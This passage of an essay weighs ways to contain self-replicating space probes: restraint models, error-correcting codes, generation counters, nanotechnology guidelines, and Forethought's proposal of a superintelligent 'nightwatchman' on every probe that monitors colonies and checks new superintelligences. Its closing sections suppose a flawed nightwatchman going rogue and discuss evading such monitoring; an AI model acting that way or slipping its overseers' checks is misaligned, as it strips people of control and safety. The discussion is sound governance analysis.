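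This result is more promising for restraint than the simple formula, since some regions can stay empty even when a third of colonies expand. But it holds only if the shell lasts. Wiley adds two changes to the model. In the first, colonies die after a certain time, and a death in the shell opens a gap through which the trapped colonies can escape. If colonies die too quickly, the civilisation disappears before it gets far, but above a threshold lifetime it can fill all the available space. In the second, every colony has a small chance in each time step of switching between expanding and abstaining. An abstaining colony on the edge needs to switch only once for expansion to start again.

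In Wiley's example, each colony has a 1 percent chance of switching policy at each step. In a shell of 100 abstaining colonies, the chance that all of them keep their policy is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, for one step and about 4 in 100,000 for ten steps. Wiley finds that with any switching chance above zero, the expansion eventually reaches every site, and that deaths and switches together fill the grid faster than either alone.

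The enclosure is also weaker against machines than against settlers. A probe has more places to stop if it doesn't need a pleasant planet, and more neighbours to choose from if it has a longer range. Doubling the range gives each star eight times as many neighbours, 40 instead of Landis's five. The chance that every neighbour abstains then falls from 13 percent to about one in 11 million. A probe can also ignore a colony's claim to its system unless the colony can keep it out. Landis's abstainers would therefore have to defend their systems and prevent one another from changing policy, which is already a form of enforcement.

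### Shared origins

The formula multiplies probabilities as if each system decided independently. In a comment on JordanStone's essay, OscarD wrote that making the decisions less independent looks like a good solution, though it would sacrifice some diversity and freedom. Colonies from a single home world could inherit the same laws, education and machines, and might all refuse for the same reason.

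Suppose the founders write a constitution that has a 90 percent chance of working perfectly everywhere. If it fails, each of 100 million systems has a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing a replicator. The average risk per system is then one in 10 million, and treating the systems as independent would give a 99.995 percent chance of at least one release per century. The correct figure is just under 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the constitution works and no system releases a replicator.

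MichaelStJules argued that a civilisation should become more confident that it is safe the longer it goes without a disaster, just as each toss that lands heads makes it more likely that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. JordanStone agreed, but asked how the civilisation could tell a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999 percent of the time. With enough systems, that difference decides the outcome. Shared origins can also mean shared faults, and Landis's colonies diverge because of the distances between them. The reply therefore works best for young colonies and for rules that machines can copy accurately. It is much weaker for civilisations that evolved separately, the case Hart and Tipler had in mind. Those civilisations might still refuse for similar reasons, but they would have no common constitution.

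### A risk that falls fast enough

A small risk repeated forever leads to certainty only if it doesn't shrink. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the chance of a release anywhere in each successive century, given that none has happened before. As long as none of these is 1, the chance of never having a release is above zero exactly when the sum

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …

is finite. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every century, the sum is 20 percent and the chance of a release at any time in the future is about 19 percent. Falling to zero isn't enough by itself. A risk of 10 percent, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5, with the first century's risk divided by the number of the century, adds up to infinity, and a release is eventually certain.

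Ord's condition is that the risk falls by some constant fraction each century, which he thinks could require a deliberate and permanent effort by humanity. Expansion makes this harder because the total risk per century, h, is then roughly the number of systems multiplied by the risk from each. If the number of systems doubles every century, the risk per system has to fall by three quarters for the total to halve. For 100 billion systems to have a combined risk of 1 percent per century, the risk from each would have to be one in 10 trillion, and Ord isn't sure that is possible.

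The speed of light eventually limits how fast the number of systems can grow. Once the frontier is moving at a constant speed, the number grows only with the cube of time, so a risk per system that keeps halving will eventually fall faster than the number of systems grows. The early period is more difficult because the number of capable systems can multiply quickly and the institutions meant to reduce the risk are new.

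Good defences would reduce the total too. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, doubts that replicators would end a galactic civilisation, because an advanced society could probably detect and destroy their weapons in time. The formula should then count only the releases that defenders fail to stop. But if 100 million systems each have a one-in-a-million risk per century and defenders stop 99 percent of releases, an average of one per century still gets through.

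### Before there are many actors

All of these calculations start with a large N, but humanity's N is currently one star system. Finnveden expects interstellar settlement to be so slow and difficult that very capable AI systems will come first and, if people manage to align them, will have plenty of time to work out solutions. Buck, another commenter, thinks people will find some way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors along with the settlers. A reader called Sharmake adds that AI progress will probably leave rogue spacefarers very little time to escape their home civilisation's control.

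This seems to be the best reply to JordanStone's version of the argument, because it removes the independent actors before the multiplication starts. It doesn't answer Hart and Tipler's version, in which other civilisations may have begun long ago without anyone's permission. It also depends on timing. JordanStone accepts that people might find solutions but worries that AI could speed up technology faster than it improves wisdom, so that ships leave too early. A later mission could probably overtake the first slow ships and bring their settlers under a common government, but this would be much harder if the settlers had already built self-replicating probes.

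## The case for building limits into the machines

If some society is going to build self-replicating machines anyway, a norm about how to build them might make them safer, whereas a norm of abstention would not. Tipler took this line when he answered the fear of mutation. According to Wiley, Tipler conceded that copies could go wrong, but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can design a machine in which any copying error is fatal to the copy. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a number calculated from the whole program, might be enough. The parent calculates it again from the copy's program, and if the two numbers differ, the copy never starts.

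### What the comparison with cells leaves out

Wiley supports Tipler by comparing probe copies to cell divisions, which puts the cancer risk for the whole Galaxy at a hundred-thousandth of one person's. But one person's risk is high, since cancer causes around 30 percent of deaths in developed countries, according to *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022). That makes the risk for one galactic mission about 3 in a million.

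That would be acceptable for a single mission. But Wiley's assumptions elsewhere in the same paper imply that alien societies should have launched between 10,000 and 100 billion missions by now. If each mission covered the Galaxy, 10,000 missions would carry a 3 percent chance of at least one cancer, and 100 billion would produce about 300,000 cancers. Wiley expects engineers to do much better than biology, but they would have to do 30 million times better to reduce the chance of any cancer across 100 billion missions to 1 percent.

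The comparison also leaves out the number of generations. Ordinary human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, so errors have limited time to build up along any one line of descent. A line of probes crossing the Galaxy in short hops could be thousands of generations long. A runaway line of probes can also move on to another star, whereas a tumour dies with its patient.

### Errors in the program and errors in the parts

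Wiley's other evidence is computer memory. Each bit in an ordinary memory chip leaks away and the computer rewrites it thousands of times a second, yet uncorrected errors are very rare. Error-correcting codes can make them rarer still. The simplest method is to store the program three times and take a majority vote on each bit. If a bit is wrong with probability p = 10^−6, a typical rate in spacecraft communications, the vote fails only when at least two of the three copies are wrong:

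3p² = 3 × 10^−12.

With five copies, three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 10p³, or 10^−17. These figures assume independent errors, so they don't cover a burst of radiation that damages every copy or a mistake in the program from the start.

Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, aim for an error rate of 10^−15, so that a million machines together stay at 10^−9, a rate that space systems routinely achieve. Holding 10^11 machines to the same standard would require a rate of 10^−20, but the resources needed for error correction grow only in proportion to the exponent. Copying only has to be accurate enough for the number of copies made. This largely answers a letter to Physics Today in which Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that infallible copying would take infinite energy, and that some probes would therefore end up cannibalising the others.

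A designer can also build the machine so that errors that get through are harmless. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, recommends a blueprint of the finished machine over a recipe of building steps, because a small change early in a recipe can alter everything that follows and occasionally produce something new that works. The survey also recommends replacing von Neumann's universal constructor, which can build anything its tape describes, with a machine that can build only itself and its products. K. Eric Drexler thought that making a mechanical replicator able to evolve would be a separate and difficult engineering goal. If so, most designs are safe from evolution by default, but each still needs checking. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the survey cites, asked whether anyone had audited a given design against its probable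 mutations. A program of a billion bits has a billion possible single-bit errors, which an auditor could perhaps simulate one by one, but it has 5 × 10^17 possible pairs of errors, too many for an audit ever to be complete.

None of this protects the hardware. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy. A slightly inaccurate lathe makes parts for a slightly worse lathe, and the quality can decline down the generations without a single bit of the program changing. In Kowald's toy model, a probe n generations from the first works at a level of

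S(n) = q^n,

where q is the fraction of function that survives each copying. Replication takes longer as S falls, and stops when S reaches 10 percent. If each copying loses 5 percent, the line dies out after 45 generations. With stars 5 light-years apart, that is 225 light-years from home. Slowing sets in well before the end, and the second 100 light-years take 114,000 years, compared with 29,000 for the first.

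This decay would contain replicators without enforcement, but the result depends heavily on q. At a loss of 1 percent per copy, the line lasts 230 generations, and at less than about 0.015 percent it could cross the Galaxy. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the decline altogether, as living cells do when their protein-making machinery is accurate enough for errors to settle at a steady level. He argues that nobody would fund this, because people with finite lives care little about probes that arrive tens of thousands of years later. However, an optimiser with no such time horizon would fund it. Wear could also disable a safety device before it disables the copying equipment, so designers shouldn't rely on decay in place of a deliberate limit.

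### Withholding supplies and instructions

Designers can deliberately make a factory depend on imports, and Ellery and Eiben build two such dependencies into their proposed lunar factory. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so the factory would import salt from Earth. Without it, the machines could not make certain magnets, clear glass, silicone plastics or the chemicals for extracting metal. The factory would also rely on a central mine near the lunar south pole for tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. Cutting off either supply, on Earth or at the mine, would stop replication.

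How well these limits work depends on where the machines operate. Ellery and Eiben note that the salt switch would not work on Mars, and that central depots become bottlenecks as the number of machines grows. A supply line is hardly possible between the stars. Ellery later wrote that only the error codes, of the 2019 safeguards, would suit an interstellar probe.

Instructions can be another imported supply. In what Freitas and Merkle call a broadcast architecture, the machine carries no building plan and follows instructions that a transmitter sends step by step. It stops copying itself when the instructions stop arriving. This works well on the Moon, where a signal from Earth arrives in 1.3 seconds. At a star 10 light-years away, the machines would keep receiving instructions for ten years after Earth stopped sending them. The probes could build a transmitter at each star, but they would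 then have to carry the plan with them, and the broadcast would no longer be an outside control.

Builders can also use radio to change a machine's instructions later. *More Recent Developments*, a history of replicator research since the 1960s, quotes Tipler's remark that a von Neumann machine can't become obsolete, because its owners can tell it by radio to build the latest devices. A machine that accepts new plans from its owners might also accept them from someone else, so the channel needs strong encryption.

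Ellery and Eiben would also fix the machines' neural networks before launch so that they can't learn, and let them receive messages but not send them to one another. They doubt that designers could allow learning and evolution within bounds, and warn that "partial control is no control". These limits conflict with Wiley's reliance on probes intelligent enough to recognise abnormal offspring. A fixed network is more predictable, but less able to deal with unforeseen conditions in a planetary system. Even the lunar factory needs some adjustment, because no two of its printed circuits come out exactly alike.

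Their most aggressive option is to have one central plant build every machine, so that no machine in the field can copy itself. They reject it as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication.

### Counting the copies

If every machine makes r copies per generation and keeps working, one machine grows after i generations to a population of

P = (1 + r)^i.

If every machine makes two copies in each generation, one machine becomes about 1.6 million after 13 generations. A designer could limit the number of copies, the number of generations, or both. Limiting only the number of copies slows growth but doesn't end it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1980 scheme in which each machine makes two copies and then stops replicating for good. This reduces the total after 13 generations to 16,383, but the population still roughly doubles with each generation.

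Ellery therefore limits the number of generations with a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. When they get too short, the cell stops dividing. Ellery's machine stores its program in magnetic cores, tiny rings that each hold one bit, with a tail of blank cores attached. Before making a copy, the machine physically removes one core from its tail, then gives the copy a tail of the same reduced length. When the tail is gone, neither parent nor copy can replicate. Removing a part is more robust than changing a number in memory. The parent's tail has to shorten too, because a parent that kept its full tail could make copies forever.

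Ellery finds this reliable if each machine makes one copy per generation. To make two copies with equal tails, a machine needs a second counter that signals when both are finished and the tail must be shortened again. If that counter jams, the machine can go on copying without using up its tail. Ellery compares this to cancer. The comparison is close, since 85 to 90 percent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and most of the others lengthen them in a different way. A jam in one parent machine produces a steady stream of extra copies, and if the copies inherit the fault, growth is exponential.

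Ellery's backup is a computer virus that each machine carries in its memory. If the machine starts a third copy in one generation, the virus activates and rewrites the machine's neural networks so that they can only output their own settings. Setting every connection to zero would be simpler, but stray metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. The virus needs its own way of counting copies, because a trigger that relied on the jammed counter would never fire. Ellery concludes that preventing uncontrolled replication takes several layers of protection.

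### Why a counter can't limit a galactic population

A builder who wants one probe at each of the Galaxy's 10^11 stars would need 37 doublings if every probe could fly to any star. A counter that stopped replication after 37 doublings would cap the population at about 1.4 × 10^11 probes.

Real probes would probably hop between nearby stars. At 10 light-years per hop, crossing 75,000 light-years takes 7,500 generations, so the builder has to set the generation counter to at least 7,500. But the counter doesn't record whether a copy went to a new star or stayed where it was. If every machine doubles at every step, that setting allows 2^7,500 machines, a number with 2,258 digits. Turning a planet's mass into a Dyson sphere takes only about 64 doublings, so a probe that began copying without restraint at its first stop could use up the whole system with more than 7,400 generations left.

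A low setting does limit how far the probes can go. A counter set to 37 keeps them within 370 light-years of home, a region with about 850,000 stars at the local density. It still doesn't protect those stars, because it permits 160,000 machines for each of them. Ellery's figure for the Galaxy, 424 billion machines from 24 generations, leaves out travel in the same way. In 24 hops of 10 light-years, the probes could reach only about 230,000 stars. (The total is also too high. It adds together the populations of all 24 generations, which counts the older machines repeatedly. The formula gives 282 billion.)

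One remedy would be a short counter that resets at each new star. Similarly, the cells that produce eggs and sperm use telomerase to keep their telomeres long from one generation to the next. But most tumours also switch on telomerase. A probe that could reset its counter would carry the mechanism most likely to cause runaway replication.

A cap on copies per site works differently. Suppose the machines may build at most ten copies in any star system, counting every copy anyone has ever built there. The total for the Galaxy can't exceed

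10 × 10^11 = 10^12,

however many generations it takes to get there. At 100 tons each, the copies use up 1,000 tons of material per system, which is less than a small asteroid.

To obey the cap, an arriving probe needs information about what earlier probes have done. A 100-ton machine is easy to miss in a planetary system, so each site would need a beacon and a lasting record of its count. A probe that misses the beacon starts a new count, and the system ends up with ten extra machines, a much milder failure than a jammed telomere. But the cap is only an instruction inside each machine, and a mutant that ignored it could pass the fault on to its copies.

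A fixed stock of some special ingredient that every machine needs would also cap the total, because the descendants could only divide what the first probe carried. At a milligram per machine, 10^11 machines would need 100 tons, as much as the NASA seed factory weighs. The ingredient would have to be something that no probe could make or find over millions of years, which would be hard to guarantee because the probes are designed to build things from local rock.

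### The Foresight guidelines

The most detailed attempt to turn such safeguards into a norm came from nanotechnology. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the field, held a workshop in California to draft rules for machines that build things molecule by molecule. The guidelines that followed require designs to limit proliferation and make replicators traceable. They also call for an audit trail, termination dates, and dependence on broadcasts or on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. A replicator that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint, which is a stronger form of Tipler's stillbirth.

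Another principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Read literally, this would forbid a self-replicating probe, since its purpose is to copy itself in such places, such as on an asteroid. The principle was written for microscopic machines on Earth, where a replicator can stay inside a factory and make products that can't replicate. For space, somebody would have to rewrite it to define which places count as controlled.

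Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, call a replicator "inherently safe" if it can't survive mutation or evolve and doesn't compete with living things for resources. On a lifeless asteroid, a machine that copied itself perfectly and endlessly would meet both conditions. The definition covers loss of control but not growth that follows instructions, so a rule for space would also need the guidelines' separate requirement to limit proliferation.

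The guidelines have never had legal force. The molecular-manufacturing company Zyvex endorsed them in 2000, and they influenced a 2003 nanotechnology bill in the US House of Representatives. The House bill called for a study of safeguards for self-replicating machines, but the final law provided only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. The latest version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), is a draft in the institute's archives. It takes the form of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein suggests that later versions might be enforced through laboratory certification, random inspections, insurance requirements and penalties.

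### Builders who leave the limits out

These safeguards protect against accidents in machines whose builders wanted them to be safe. Someone who wants an unbounded replicator can leave out the counter, store the full plan on board and design the machine to run on ordinary rock. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get round most guidelines and built-in controls. One argument against bans in the guidelines is that a 99.99 percent effective ban leaves development to the 0.01 percent who ignore it, but those people could ignore a design standard too. Freitas and Merkle's position also includes a legal ban, though only on replicators that aren't inherently safe.

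A design standard would make breaches easier to recognise. If every lawful replicator had to come from a certified design, broadcast its identity and keep a record of its copies, an inspector wouldn't have to guess what the builder intended. A machine without the record would be in breach whatever its purpose. Certified builders would also have the skill to spot a suspicious design and a commercial reason to report it.

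A total ban has the same advantage in a simpler form, because any replicator is a breach. The case for certification therefore has to rest on compliance. If people can legally have a lunar factory, fewer have a reason to work in secret, and inspectors have fewer hidden projects to find. That seems plausible for companies and governments that want the factory's products, but certification makes no difference to someone who wants unlimited growth for its own sake.

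Some limits are also much easier to check than others. An inspector has to open the machine and understand its memory to verify a telomere counter, but an observer can verify a cap of ten copies per system by counting them, and could detect a large enough excess from a distance by its waste heat. Certification could therefore work well on the Moon, where inspectors can visit and Earth can withhold the salt. If a breach occurred at a star 1,000 light-years away, the news would take 1,000 years to reach Earth, and only someone already at the star could respond in time.

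## The case for sending enforcement with every expedition, or delaying expansion

On Earth, the law mostly works by punishing people after they break it, and this fails between the stars. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, writing as Phil Torres in Nautilus in 2018, gives the example of Gliese 581 d, a planet 20.4 light-years away. If a colony there released an unbounded replicator, the news would take 20.4 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 years to arrive. A 100-ton seed that doubled every year could in theory complete the 64 doublings needed to build a Dyson sphere 38 years before the fleet arrived.

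In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for superintelligence, describes a scenario in which an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy. Civilisations in neighbouring galaxies may need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and it isn't clear who is responsible for responding. An expedition would take a lot of resources, so each civilisation would rather strengthen its own defences and let another send one.

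Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that one expedition is enough, and that stopping the aggressor is worth twice as much to each neighbour as an expedition costs. If two neighbours can't coordinate, in equilibrium each stays at home half the time, so a quarter of the time nobody goes. With a thousand neighbours, nobody goes about half the time.

Threats of retaliation may also fail. Torres points out that with billions of civilisations, a victim might never work out who attacked it. A threat also has no effect on someone with nothing to lose, such as a builder who only wants the copies to spread and doesn't care what happens at home once they have left.

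The astrophysicist Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, thinks communication delays become a problem only much farther out. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours. Messages to nearby stars would take years or decades, which in his view is comparable to the delays in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. But Forethought cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, about 17 times as long. People who lived 17 times as long as we do, or about 1,400 years, might find that delay tolerable, but their longer lives wouldn't slow down a factory that doubles every year.

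### What every probe would carry

Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local, and has to prevent violations because nobody can punish them in time. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a nightwatchman, a superintelligence that enforces a short universal code wherever the probe settles. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its citizens.

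The proposal develops a passing remark in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement, as quoted by Forethought, suggests putting a nightwatchman on every colonising probe as one possible way to enforce property rights, so that no colony could launch probes to take what other people own. Forethought adds prohibitions on destroying the universe and on creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The first may never be needed, since Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25 percent.

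After landing, the nightwatchman has to stay stronger than anything the colony can build. It would monitor the colony's industrial growth and check every new superintelligence, which must either share the nightwatchman's aims or be unable to interfere with it. This could be the hardest part. If the nightwatchman starts with 1,000 times the colony's industrial capacity and doesn't grow, a colony that doubles its capacity every year will catch up in about ten years. So the nightwatchman has to limit the colony's growth, take a share of it, or build factories of its own, which would make it a replicator too.

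The nightwatchman would also audit how the colonists use computing power and other resources, since a computer can run a simulation full of suffering as easily as any other program. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. A lineage could no longer claim the frontier by dropping the rules, because enforcement would spread as fast as settlement.

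Colonists could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce their contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth wants somebody in the Andromeda galaxy to run digital copies of him. Andy, who lives there, wants Earl to run hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. From a distance, the two kinds of computing may look the same. If Andy cheats, Earl will have kept his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both sides comply. It might also collect taxes for shared projects such as research, though Forethought is less sure about that.

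Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen new rules, for example after a vote or when someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Votes and warnings would both travel slowly. If voters throughout the Galaxy sent their ballots to its centre, those at the edge would wait about 100,000 years for the result. Eventually the expansion of the universe would cut off the most distant settlements from further updates. Forethought expects scientists to have found the important dangers before anyone leaves, so new warnings should rarely be needed.

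The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once civilisation has settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, although nothing would prevent astronomical suffering inside it.

### What the code leaves out

The code limits people to what they own but doesn't limit replication itself. A replicator that spread into a neighbour's system would be in breach, but one that turned all of its owner's planets into copies of itself would be legal, unless it caused suffering or threatened the universe. Somebody who owned a million stars could use up all of them. The nightwatchman therefore deals with loss of control and theft, while whoever allocates the property must decide how much replication to allow when the machines obey their owners.

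Enforcement would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, which is at least 10^15 systems. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each nightwatchman could have at most a 10^−17 chance of ever failing.

Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (software mathematically proven to meet its specification) could achieve this. Redundancy works very well against random copying errors. But a proof only shows that the software meets its specification, so someone still has to specify "astronomical suffering" in a way that a clever colonist can't get round. The most important rule for replicators, a ban on launching probes without a nightwatchman, looks much easier to specify.

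### Six requirements and a single authority

JordanStone, who argued that scattered settlements make a galaxy-wide disaster almost certain, lists six things a government would need to prevent one. The nightwatchman meets some of these requirements better than others.

| What JordanStone requires | What Forethought proposes |
|---|---|
| It spreads ahead of civilisation, or at least with it | A nightwatchman travels on every probe |
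| Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it | It stays stronger than the colony and checks new superintelligences |
| It knows every possible route to a galactic disaster or astronomical suffering | Settlers wait until science is nearly complete, and updates follow them |
| It can observe any activity that might lead there | It audits computing and large industry |
| It has the power to stop anyone | It can block launches and forbidden projects |
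| It can identify emerging alien civilisations, and join or work with them | Taxes might pay for defence against aliens, but nobody would police them |

JordanStone says the third, fourth and fifth requirements "basically describe God". The third seems the weakest, because nobody can tell when a list of dangers is complete, and JordanStone assumes the essay's list covers fewer than half of the dangers. Replicators, at least, are a danger everyone already knows about.

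A system that met the first five requirements would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. By this definition, the first unsupervised colony would end any singleton at home, which is another reason to settle enforcement before launch.

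Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic republic rather than a dictatorship. It could also be a barely noticeable superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise lets people live as they like. This is close to the nightwatchman, which came 21 years later. Or it could be a moral code that enforces itself without police. If followers of the code treat one another better than they treat outsiders, and enough people follow it, outsiders do better by joining. But Bostrom adds that followers must be able to monitor compliance, which the delays between stars make difficult. An unbounded replicator that needs nothing from its neighbours would also lose little by staying outside.

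Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton. The main danger is that the singleton will be a bad one. When an ordinary state fails, its people can leave, other states can intervene, and better-run countries offer an example to copy. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, because no state or place would be outside its control.

### Waiting, or staying at home

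JordanStone proposes banning interstellar travel until people have found solutions to the dangers and to the problem of governing a galaxy. There may be time to do that, since in June 2025 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a one-in-four chance that the first interstellar mission would leave by 2116, and their median date was 2248. JordanStone also mentions expanding only into virtual worlds and using the physical universe for materials.

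Torres goes further, and in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* called every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable". As the philosopher John Danaher sets out the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), peace needs some equivalent of Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a power strong enough to keep everyone in order. Nobody can build one that works across space, because settlers will evolve into mutually suspicious species, messages will take too long, and future weapons will be too destructive for deterrence. So a civilisation that spreads can't rule out a catastrophic war. Torres would compare the options by their worst outcomes, and therefore favours staying put.

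The nightwatchman is meant to rebut the second premise. Torres has in mind a central government that sends out police and judges, but a Leviathan already present in every colony wouldn't have to send anyone.

Torres took inspiration from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that expansion into space makes human extinction more likely. Deudney worries, among other things, that the rockets that reach space also carry nuclear warheads, and that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can steer one towards it. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, counts both Torres and Deudney among those who think colonisation is on balance a terrible idea. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, looks instead for institutions that would reduce the geopolitical risks of expanding.

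Danaher isn't convinced by Torres, and suspects that isolation makes war less likely. Colonies that share no resources and hardly communicate have little to fight about, and few people would care what their neighbours 200 light-years away were doing. Ćirković agrees that plunder would not be worthwhile, since defenders would have a large advantage and attackers could always take one of billions of undefended stars instead. These are good answers to the fear of war, but they don't help much with replicators, because an unbounded replicator would keep spreading and could use the undefended stars to make more copies of itself.

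Similarly, replicators could do plenty of harm without a weapon that destroys galaxies, because they collect their energy star by star as they spread. Ćirković's argument against such weapons does make a single superweapon look absurd. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much energy as 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass became energy.

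Ćirković's moral objection is harder to dismiss. Torres fears the diversity that space would bring, but technology will probably make people more diverse on Earth too, where they will live closer together. Anyone who accepts the argument would have to suppress diversity on Earth as well. Ćirković finds that repugnant and considers the loss of such freedoms as bad as personal extinction or worse. He notes that much of the objection could also apply to Bostrom's singleton. It applies less to the nightwatchman, which would let colonists become whatever they liked as long as they followed the code.

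Ćirković also points out that if other civilisations exist, humans who stay at home leave the universe to them. Even Torres accepts that the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. These are strong arguments against never leaving, but much weaker ones against waiting a few centuries.

Waiting would sacrifice little compared with what is at stake. If a settled future would last ten billion years and be equally valuable throughout, a delay of 1,000 years would lose one ten-millionth of its value, ignoring the galaxies that drift out of reach in the meantime. The risk of a natural disaster during the delay is a larger expected loss. Ćirković uses a benchmark of one in 100 million per year for human extinction by an asteroid, or one in 100,000 over 1,000 years. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by slightly more than one in 100,000.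 Colonies inside the Solar System, which JordanStone's ban would not affect, would remove most of the asteroid risk anyway.

The two positions overlap. Forethought also wants to delay expansion until people have designed the nightwatchman and agreed on its rules. A ban on interstellar travel, in turn, needs somebody to inspect launch sites and stop offenders, which is the nightwatchman's job within a single star system, where signal delays are hours.

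### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

Forethought admits that its proposal is a lock-in event, a decision that later generations may be unable to reverse. A long and rigid code could stop moral progress, but a short or easily changed one would give rogues a way round it. Forethought therefore proposes keeping the code as narrow as safety allows and settling the final version only after careful reflection. It compares this with more drastic plans, such as turning everything into hedonium or letting a wise AI make all the important decisions, and thinks the nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in that avoids catastrophe.

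Another remedy is to make the arrangement expire. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that major new institutions should lapse unless their members reauthorise them. His example is Intelsat, the US-led satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements opened after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. He says the temporary start helped to persuade other countries to join. Expiry suits the period before launch very well but suits a distant nightwatchman badly, because if the renewal message failed to arrive, the colony would either lose its nightwatchman or keep it under rules that had lapsed.

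A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather learn by trial than divide up the universe at once. Society could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat. About seven more steps would give each person a full share of the Sun's output. The trials would probably expose many bad rules, and organisers could imitate interstellar distance by delaying messages. But the trials couldn't show how a colony behaves after 10,000 years on its own.

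Forethought leaves open who should vote on the code and how. *AI 2040*'s supplement discusses markets and democratic procedures for choosing prohibitions, but they all assume that someone can already enforce the result. The people in charge at the time may not wait for a good procedure. *Carving up the future*, another essay on the forum, warns that groups in power could negotiate terms for the far future long before any probe leaves, quickly and on the basis of poor knowledge and outdated morals. Such a treaty would be hard to undo even with nothing in space to enforce it. Undoing it might be impossible once a nightwatchman enforces it, so the rules need broad agreement before anybody builds one.

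### When the guard is the danger

If every nightwatchman is identical, one bug could affect them all, and they would be the strongest power in every settled system. Forethought suggests designing them in very different ways, but each extra design is another chance of a flaw that lets one system go rogue. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1 percent chance that the nightwatchmen in every system are flawed. With ten independent designs, the chance that all are flawed falls to 10^−20, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10 percent. Diversity therefore lowers the risk of losing every system to the nightwatchmen themselves, but raises the risk from dangers like replicators and vacuum decay, where one failure may be enough for disaster.

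A compromise would be to put three different designs on every probe and let the majority decide. If their flaws are independent, the chance that two or more are flawed is about 0.03 percent. But the flaws might not be independent, because the same misunderstanding of the code could get into all three. Each design would also need protection from the other two.

The surveillance would have to be extensive. A nightwatchman must detect attempts to build superweapons, launch ships or disable its monitoring, and Forethought thinks it might have to monitor every large industrial site. Forethought hopes for systems that detect violations without revealing anything else, and for looser checks on rules such as tax laws, where a few violations would not be catastrophic.

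How much privacy a nightwatchman leaves people depends on how small a dangerous project can be. A 10-kilogram probe like the one in Ivliev's forecast needs about 4.5 × 10^13 joules to reach 1 percent of the speed of light, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in half a day. Reaching 99 percent would take the same station's output for 174 years. Monitoring large industry would therefore detect the fast probes, but it could miss a slow one unless the nightwatchman also inspected small workshops.

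One objection is that somebody might leave before the system exists. Whether a pursuer could catch them in time depends on the same difference in speed. If a probe leaves at 1 percent of the speed of light and a pursuer follows 100 years later at 10 percent, the pursuer catches up after 11 years, well short of the nearest star. If the probe travels at 90 percent and the pursuer at 99 percent, the chase lasts 1,000 years and ends 990 light-years from home, assuming the probe hasn't stopped to make copies on the way.

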